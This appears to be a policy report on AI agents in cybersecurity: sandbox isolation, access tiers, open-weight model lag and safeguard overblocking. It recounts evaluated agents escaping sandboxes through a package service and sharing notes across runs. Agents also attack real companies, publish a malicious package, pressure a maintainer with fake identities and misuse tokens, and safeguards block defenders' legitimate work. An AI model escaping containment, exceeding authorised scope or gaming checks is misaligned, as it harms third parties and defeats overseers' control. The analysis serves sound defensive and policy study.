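In this invented example, an online shop hires a security firm to attack a copy of its website, and the firm gives most of the work to an agent. The firm runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container would use fewer resources, but it shares the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core could expose everything else on the host. The virtual machine holds testing tools and nothing about the firm's other clients. The firm keeps the model's API key outside the virtual machine, where the agent cannot copy it, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends for security evaluations.

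A firewall outside the virtual machine blocks all outgoing traffic except to the model and the test site. The agent has no account on the firewall, so it cannot change the rules. The firm also writes the limits into the agent's instructions, with a list of permitted targets and actions. Anthropic advises wording such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description is wrong, the agent may treat a real system as part of the exercise.

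The agent needs a customer account to test what a logged-in user could do. The shop creates one that works only on the test site and expires at the end of the day, so a thief would gain little from the password.

In the afternoon, the agent finds a password for a database on another server. That server is not on the list, so the firewall blocks the connection and the agent has to request permission. A person or a second model can review such requests. In Codex's auto-review feature, for example, a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. The second model can block a command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. Here, however, only the shop can authorise an attack on the database server. Once it agrees, the firm adds the server to the list and opens the firewall to it.

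The firm's limits do not cover the target, so the shop has to isolate its test copy too. An agent that takes over the shop's web server can use any connection that server has, perhaps to the internet or to the live order system, and this traffic never passes through the firm's firewall.

The agent also reads text from the target, where someone may have planted instructions to redirect it. OpenAI reports that such instructions redirected Astra in an estimated 8.5% of Gray Swan's test scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the firm's limits, a redirected agent could still damage the test site but would have no direct way to send the findings to an outsider.

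### Why isolation does not stop an attacker

These barriers work only if the operator chooses to use them. An attacker can run an agent on their own computer with no firewall, list of targets or reviewer. If they use a hosted model, its developer can still block requests or close the account, but does not control the computer that executes the commands. If they use an open-weight model, the developer controls neither the computer nor access to the model. Isolation therefore contains errors and overreach by agents whose operators mean well, but does little against deliberate misuse.

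A developer could enforce isolation on its customers by running the agents on its own servers and offering no other access. This would suit tests of public websites, but a company that wants its internal network tested would have to give the developer's machines access to it. OpenAI has so far relied on advice. In August, it told Daybreak customers to keep security agents away from production systems and the open internet, and strongly encouraged those using Codex to switch from full access to auto-review.

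### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark with its classifiers off to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could fetch files from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service. They were looking for answers to the benchmark and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, might have them.

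Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

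One agent used an application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's technology chief said the platform remained secure, but that the customer running the application had left an entry point that let anyone execute code.

Several of OpenAI's barriers failed in turn. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls stopped it from connecting to the internet directly, so it went through the package service. Many sandboxes shared this service and a single set of credentials for it. Agents used the credentials to leave each other notes there, without exploiting any flaw, and could then build on each other's discoveries. A separate, read-only credential for each run would have made this harder but might not have prevented it, since agents found another way to leave notes after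 OpenAI removed the shared credentials.

OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet around May 26. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the package service offline after an outage in early July, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's first public account credits Hugging Face's security team and its own agents with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems.

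OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network controls. It also expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment knowing what the incident looked like, and a different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

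The tasks themselves contributed to the problem. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An agent that cannot succeed legitimately keeps looking for other ways to succeed, so checking that a task has a solution also helps contain the agent.

### Anthropic's accidental internet access

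OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misconfiguration had left test machines at Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, connected to the internet. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access.

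In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

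The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees the newest model's behaviour as a possible sign of progress but cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

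The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later review of 481 million transcripts put the total at four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its security evaluations and added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. When the classifier finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, by having the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

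### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise on simulated networks in July 2026, with the developers' classifiers turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

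The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agent from succeeding.

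No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. The setup lacked a limit on what agents could do online and real-time monitoring of their activity. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

A simple list of permitted websites might not have prevented the attack. Many security tools come from GitHub, so a list that let agents download them could also have let agents propose code there. Network controls would have needed to allow downloads while blocking new accounts, uploads and messages. AISI is now building finer controls into these exercises and adding live monitoring that can block actions. It also requires evaluators to justify internet access in each case.

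The agents' instructions had not ruled out contacting real people, and some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. These flaws cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs with the correct instructions.

### How well models keep to an authorised scope

AISI later simulated this situation for Astra. The model had to solve a difficult security exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models produced the responses to its commands, so it could not reach any real system.

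Astra carried out malicious actions such as supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The clearer instruction took almost no effort and prevented about 97% of the attacks. But at that rate, an evaluator should still expect about four attacks in 1,000 runs, which is a good reason to have a firewall as well.

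Astra often considered whether an action was in scope before going ahead anyway. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it proceeded after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results overstate the danger. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly judged parts of real environments to be fake, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little reassurance.

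When AISI published its report, it was not yet certain at what point during the July incident Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real. Its early analysis gave mixed results.

OpenAI's own tests show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, without the safeguards that would normally surround either model.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review has just blocked an action | Retrying it or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
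| The environment shows a warning or denies access | Looking for a way around the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Work in realistic office applications | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The tests differ too much to compare the rows, and a perfect score in one setting is weak evidence about behavior in another. Astra did not touch the traps in OpenAI's hardest exploit tasks but took malicious actions in 12% of AISI's simulations.

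Tighter permissions could prevent some of the failures seen in the simulated coding work. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without permission. When another user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. Limiting credentials would address this weakness more reliably than asking the model to ignore what it finds, because an agent cannot use a token that its environment does not contain.

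### Isolation inside the companies

Developers use their strongest models, often with fewer safeguards, long before customers get them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other agent work. It also says the model would sometimes take misaligned actions to complete its tasks.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that month and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and retired some shared internal services. Such measures address the weaknesses that the July incidents exposed, but Anthropic concedes that the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

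OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In August, it announced that it was pausing internal projects involving the model if they did not yet meet stricter requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring. The model also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent.

The Sandbox Bench test shows why several layers are necessary. OpenAI gave the models 22 targets, with source code, based on components of its internal systems, such as the programs that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. Nearly all the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI surrounds these components with containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines, so it does not rely on any of them alone. If Astra had a 45% chance of breaking each of three independent layers, it would get through all three about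 9% of the time. But layers are rarely fully independent, and a shared service like OpenAI's package supplier can offer a way around several at once.

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful actions that isolation fails to block. To test it, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's internal services while hiding what it was doing. A monitor built for the test, which read the model's reasoning and actions, caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. An agent could keep running for hours after a lower-priority alert, and one ran for much longer after the June 27 alert.

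### What the limits cost

Isolation removes tools and information that an agent could use for legitimate work. OpenAI now runs an updated version of ExploitGym that is fully offline and does not let agents install packages during a run. This works for a benchmark because its designers know in advance which tools the agent will need. During a penetration test, however, an agent may discover an unfamiliar database and need a tool that nobody included. Someone then has to check the tool and bring it into the sandbox while the agent waits.

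Reviewing actions also takes time. An agent that needs approval at midnight may wait until its supervisor wakes up, which loses much of the benefit of running it overnight. If the firm approves groups of actions in advance, the agent works faster but can do more damage before anyone notices a mistake.

OpenAI tested such approvals in office applications by giving models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so it prevented far fewer errors with the better-behaved model. The published results do not show how many tasks the models completed or how long users had to wait, so they are not enough to judge whether the interruptions are worthwhile.

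With automatic monitoring, an agent doesn't have to wait for a person unless the monitor raises an alarm. However, OpenAI warns that false alarms may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue. Elsewhere, including on the API, the task stops, so a company that has built an automated defence on the API could lose it during an incident.

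Monitoring also uses computing power, because another model has to read the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI monitors nearly all external use of Astra with tools and describes the computing power required as "significant", but gives no figure. For some API requests, however, the system can send an alert but cannot link the requests into one session or pause them automatically.

The developers' own research also slowed. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger training runs until late August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

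## Routes to the same capability that access control does not cover

Refusals, classifiers, access tiers and sandboxes all restrict models that a developer runs itself. An attacker can avoid these controls and get a similar capability by downloading an open-weight model, building a better harness around a weak model, using a competing model with looser rules, stealing a restricted model's weights, or training a copy on its answers. Access control therefore mostly delays attackers, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

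### Open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can train away the refusals and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

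These models are also cheap to run. At list prices, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro made less progress in each.

### How far open models trail

AISI estimates the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The result depends on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that V4-Pro lagged by about eight months across all capabilities, not just hacking.

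| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three better-defended networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

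The last row is the most important because it concerns the level of skill that led Anthropic to restrict its models. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still well short of that level. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to run an attacker's code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average. On a 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the US models, though K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

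Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model at that level and concludes that open-weight models' lag has stayed about the same since July. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro completed one of the new networks in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, a difference too small to rank them. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so the testers did not need a jailbreak.

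K3.1 Pro's similar results on simulated networks do not prove that it writes exploits as well as Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, yet it built far fewer complete exploits. But open models can already produce serious exploits. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could copy files from a visitor's computer. The visitor only had to open the page in Firefox.

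In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot published the first open one about five months later, slightly sooner than forecast. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold even earlier, but he says he is not a cyber expert, and AISI's tests are better evidence. Published tests do not yet show that many companies have reached this level.

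The restricted models have also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, which both Astra models had solved by the beginning of December. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long as those the leading models can. Open models may therefore stay behind indefinitely but still become good enough to break into most organisations.

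### Better harnesses around weaker models

A harness can make a weak model more capable by dividing the work into stages, running several agents at once, keeping notes and testing each idea. It is ordinary software, so anyone with a copy can use it without a developer's permission.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with agents based on a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The harness used fixed rules to pick out suspicious code, then ran the program on inputs the researchers wrote by hand, using a tool that detects memory errors. This pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

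Riegler and colleagues then removed the hand-built parts and had the model write its own test inputs. It triggered none of the nine flaws. Its inputs included placeholder text and unfinished commands. The model cited the correct line of source code for two flaws but correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that capability belongs to the model, the harness and the test together, so restricting access to one model is necessary but not sufficient. The same result also supports a more favourable view of access control, because someone with a weak model and no expertise found nothing they could use, and the successful harness took months of skilled work. The researchers accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build a harness, and that everyone else can use one once somebody publishes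 it.

The second reading fits this experiment better. The pipeline's rules and handwritten inputs found seven of the nine flaws, and another component had also found the only flaw credited to the model. The pipeline would probably have done nearly as well without a language model. The researchers had also refined the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score does not indicate how it would perform on unfamiliar software.

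A test on a real browser gives stronger evidence that harnesses matter. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* presents AgentFlow, a program that designs harnesses automatically. It runs a team of agents against the target and uses signals from the target to identify which part of the harness failed. It then rewrites that part, which can be the agents' roles, instructions, tools or ways of sharing information. Using Kimi K2.5, an older open-weight model than K3, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome, including two critical ones that allow an escape from the browser's sandbox.

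According to Riegler and colleagues, Google confirmed all ten flaws, and the search used 192 graphics processors for seven days. That is about 32,000 processor-hours, or roughly $65,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A criminal group could afford this, but most individual attackers could not. An attacker would also have to turn the flaws into a working attack, which is where restricted models have their largest advantage.

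Smaller projects support the same conclusion. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a researcher's harness in which one agent directs the others through a fixed series of stages. The harness used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to reproduce flaws that frontier models had found and to discover new ones.

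*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes an exploitation harness that combines parallel agents, shared memory and expert knowledge. With GLM-5.2 it solved 97.5% of Cybench, an older set of security exercises, and with GLM-5.3 it solved 157 tasks in ExploitGym, or about 17% if it used the same 898 tasks as OpenAI did in July. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a newer version of ExploitGym, so a good harness does not seem to have made GLM-5.3 as capable as GPT-6 Cyber at building exploits.

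The model also matters when the harness stays the same. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in building Linux exploits. Defenders with access to a restricted model can use good harnesses too, and Anthropic gives the tools it developed for Glasswing to qualifying security teams. Better harnesses therefore let attackers do more with open models without necessarily reducing defenders' lead.

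### Rival models with looser rules

A company's restrictions have much less effect if a competitor offers a similar model with fewer restrictions, which can happen quickly. Riegler and colleagues point out that AISI published its evaluation of a rival to Mythos Preview on April 30, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced its model. The rival scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10.

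That rival was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had its own safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations in the government tests. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, so for a short time the company could have monitored everyone who used the model.

A hosted model with looser rules is less useful to a careful attacker than an open-weight one, because its developer can keep records, close accounts or tighten the rules. Other governments can also put pressure on the developer. These measures don't work on a copy someone has already downloaded.

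### Distillation from a restricted model

In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most useful training data for cyber skills would probably be complete records of an agent's work, including the commands that failed and how the agent corrected them.

Run-time controls offer some protection against distillation because a copy can learn only from what the original releases. If classifiers block exploit development, the collected answers will contain a lot of programming and very little exploitation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at exploits. This would fit K3's 32% score on ExploitBench, which it earned by completing the easier stages of an exploit without ever reaching the last. But less practice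 or less computing power could produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence of distillation.

Blocking exploit requests also cannot keep all exploitation skill out of a model trained on a stronger model's answers. Opus 5 became much better at exploitation without deliberate training on it, so a model that learns general programming from a stronger one probably gains some offensive skill too. Developers can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but resellers mix many customers' requests and can save the answers themselves.

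### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would remove the lag, because the thief would get the restricted model itself without the safeguards around it. The size of the files gives defenders some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about three months if the developer limited outgoing traffic from those machines to one megabit per second. In practice, the limit has to leave room for the model's answers to users, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

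The thief would also need enough specialised hardware to run the model. This makes theft most useful to states and well-funded criminals, whom vetting is also least likely to stop. Unlike a company that publishes weights, these groups have a reason to keep the copy to themselves, so theft could give a few dangerous attackers the newest capability without making it available to everyone.

In the Mythos Preview incident, outsiders used the model through a contractor's environment, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they copied its weights. It is only mildly reassuring that no theft is known, since anyone who stole the weights would try to hide it.

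### What attackers were using in late 2026

The best evidence that attackers already use some of these routes is the NCSC's November report, which linked the rise in AI-assisted attacks to cheap open models and resold access. Martin adds that security teams originally designed the hacking frameworks involved to test their own defences. Artex, the framework receiving the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

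The agency also found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Tighter access to Mythos or Astra would probably have prevented few of these attacks, because they did not require a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. The finding is weaker evidence about rarer and more serious attacks, which such models could make easier.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI more often but had not yet exploited most of the new flaws, which would leave defenders some time to fix them.

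### How much a head start is worth

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that powerful offensive capabilities can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. That claim is too strong if the aim is only to delay attackers. The open model K3 failed to complete a single exploit in July, which shows that the restricted models still had capabilities that open ones lacked.

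Lambert doubts the value of the delay for a different reason. He argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He largely stood by this at the end of October, but a run of critical vulnerabilities that month had made him nervous. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release support his view, but by then defenders had spent months using restricted models to fix flaws, which they could not have done before an April release.

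The benefit of the head start depends on how long it is relative to how quickly defenders fix flaws. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose defenders have a list of flaws and fix half of those remaining every h months. After a lead of L months, they have fixed a share 1 − 2^(−L/h) of the flaws, and a share 2^(−L/h) is still open.

| Lead over attackers | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
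|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 21% |
| 6 months | 75% | 29% |
| 7 months | 80% | 33% |
| 10 months | 90% | 44% |

In this example, faster patching helps more than a longer restriction. Defenders who fix half their remaining flaws every three months fix more in four months than slow defenders do in ten. Checking and reporting flaws also takes up part of the lead. If it takes two of the six months, the fast defenders fix 60% of the flaws instead of 75%.

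The first Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights became public, and those that joined in June had about five months' access before the release. The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous and doesn't include new ones. In practice, defenders can fix the worst flaws first, but an attacker may need only one remaining flaw.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

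Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. It gives these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
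| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, so false alarms do not explain the small number of patches. Most candidates had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human checking limits the pace and that it has many confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, which saves time but leaves maintainers to identify any false alarms.

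Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, while the slow case in the calculation predicts 29% after six months. The comparison is a little harsh because many of the reports were recent. But the models had already found 23,019 candidates by May 22, and even if all 629 patches fixed flaws on that list, maintainers would have fixed under 3% of it more than five months later.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers were also so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were also handling many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

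Companies that own their code seem to have used the time better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Claude Security used the less capable Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, but Anthropic has not published how many they fixed.

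The open-source backlog may also be less dangerous than its size suggests. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but he used Anthropic's records.

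He also found that those records did not match. Nearly five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Infrequent updates may explain some of the difference. Anthropic could also be undercounting, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

A patch protects only the systems it is installed on. After the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organisations to patch within hours and make fewer of their systems reachable from the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Reducing exposure also helps against the thousands of flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed.

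## Who is shut out, and what that costs defence

A head start over attackers helps only the defenders who can use it. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for months before anyone could download a comparable model, but most people who look after software had only the public models, with all their safeguards on. Some lose a few minutes when a safeguard blocks them by mistake, while others don't qualify for the access they need, can't afford it, or have nobody to use it. In June 2026, a US government order briefly cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two newest models.

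### Blocks in ordinary work

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that version-control software runs automatically. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and directed Helton to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic approved Helton's application within days and warned that ransomware was still prohibited, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware.

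Attackers can hide malicious code in hooks, so there was some reason for the first block. One person's experience with one model, Opus 4.7, doesn't show how often either mistake happened. But it is a clear case of a control that hindered an honest user and, after Anthropic loosened it, failed to enforce the limit that was supposed to remain.

Fable 5 drew more complaints in June. Matt Suiche, a long-time security specialist, told TechCrunch (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026) that merely asking for secure code could get a user downgraded to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy allowed secure coding, so this was a mistake in applying the policy. Suiche suspected a keyword filter. Anthropic describes a more elaborate system that reads the model's activations, but users cannot easily distinguish it from a keyword filter if it reacts to the subject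 of a request.

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. Its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that the team first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting the attacker's commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days.

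Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, writes that switching models delayed the response, though it does not estimate by how much. It adds that Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business, and that most organisations could not have changed models at such short notice. An open-weight model was good enough because the response team needed a model that would read the evidence, not the most capable one available.

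Nobody seems to have surveyed defenders about how often safeguards block them. The closest figure comes from a student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, in which models refused 12.2% of authorised requests. Scale Labs gives a refusal rate of 18.9% for incident response, the kind of work Hugging Face was doing. Those models date from 2024, and students may phrase requests differently from a company's security staff. Cisco Talos recommends that organisations measure their own refusal rates. If enough organisations published theirs, researchers could compare current models in real use.

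### Checking a published flaw on one's own server

Suppose a small company stores customers' files on its own server. The maker of the server's software announces a serious flaw and releases a patch. Installing the patch means shutting the service down during working hours, so the administrator wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on this server.

The administrator first asks a model to explain the announcement and compare it with the server's version and settings. The public models should help, since this is ordinary maintenance. The server runs an affected version, but the faulty feature appears to be switched off.

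To test whether that setting protects the server, the administrator has to send the input that triggers the flaw, preferably to a copy of the server with no customer data. Most public models will not write that input for an ordinary account. Anthropic places this kind of validation in Defense Access, and aims to decide on requests for it within two days.

An administrator who applies on Monday might therefore not get permission to test until Wednesday. Long before then, an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could turn the patch into an exploit. The sensible choice is to install the patch at once or take the server off the internet. An ordinary scanner can test for a well-known flaw such as Log4Shell without any AI model.

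With access already in place, the administrator could run the test on Monday. If the copy crashes, the server is exposed. If nothing happens, the administrator still can't be sure, because the model may have written the wrong input for that version. A serious attempt at a complete exploit would be a better test, but Anthropic allows that only with Red Team Access. Few administrators need that access for this purpose, since they can patch without knowing exactly what an attacker could do. After patching, they can send the same input again to check that the flaw is gone.

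The waiting time therefore mainly hurts defenders who apply after an emergency has started. A large security team is likely to have arranged access in advance, but a small company may first learn of the programme from a block message, as Helton did.

### Maintainers, small firms and hospitals

A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, but not for the higher tiers. The programme is not available on the free plan, and Pro users pay for Mythos models with usage credits on top of their subscription.

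Volunteers are also short of time, which helps explain the backlog of unpatched Glasswing reports. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund provides the $35 million in credits that the company announced in August. The credits go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most maintainers can benefit only indirectly at first.

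The credits pay for the use of Claude, which is not what an overloaded volunteer lacks most. Anthropic's earlier direct donations to open-source security organisations came to $4 million, about a ninth of the value of the credits. Credits can still save maintainers time if another organisation uses them to write and test good patches, but someone who knows the project has to review the patches.

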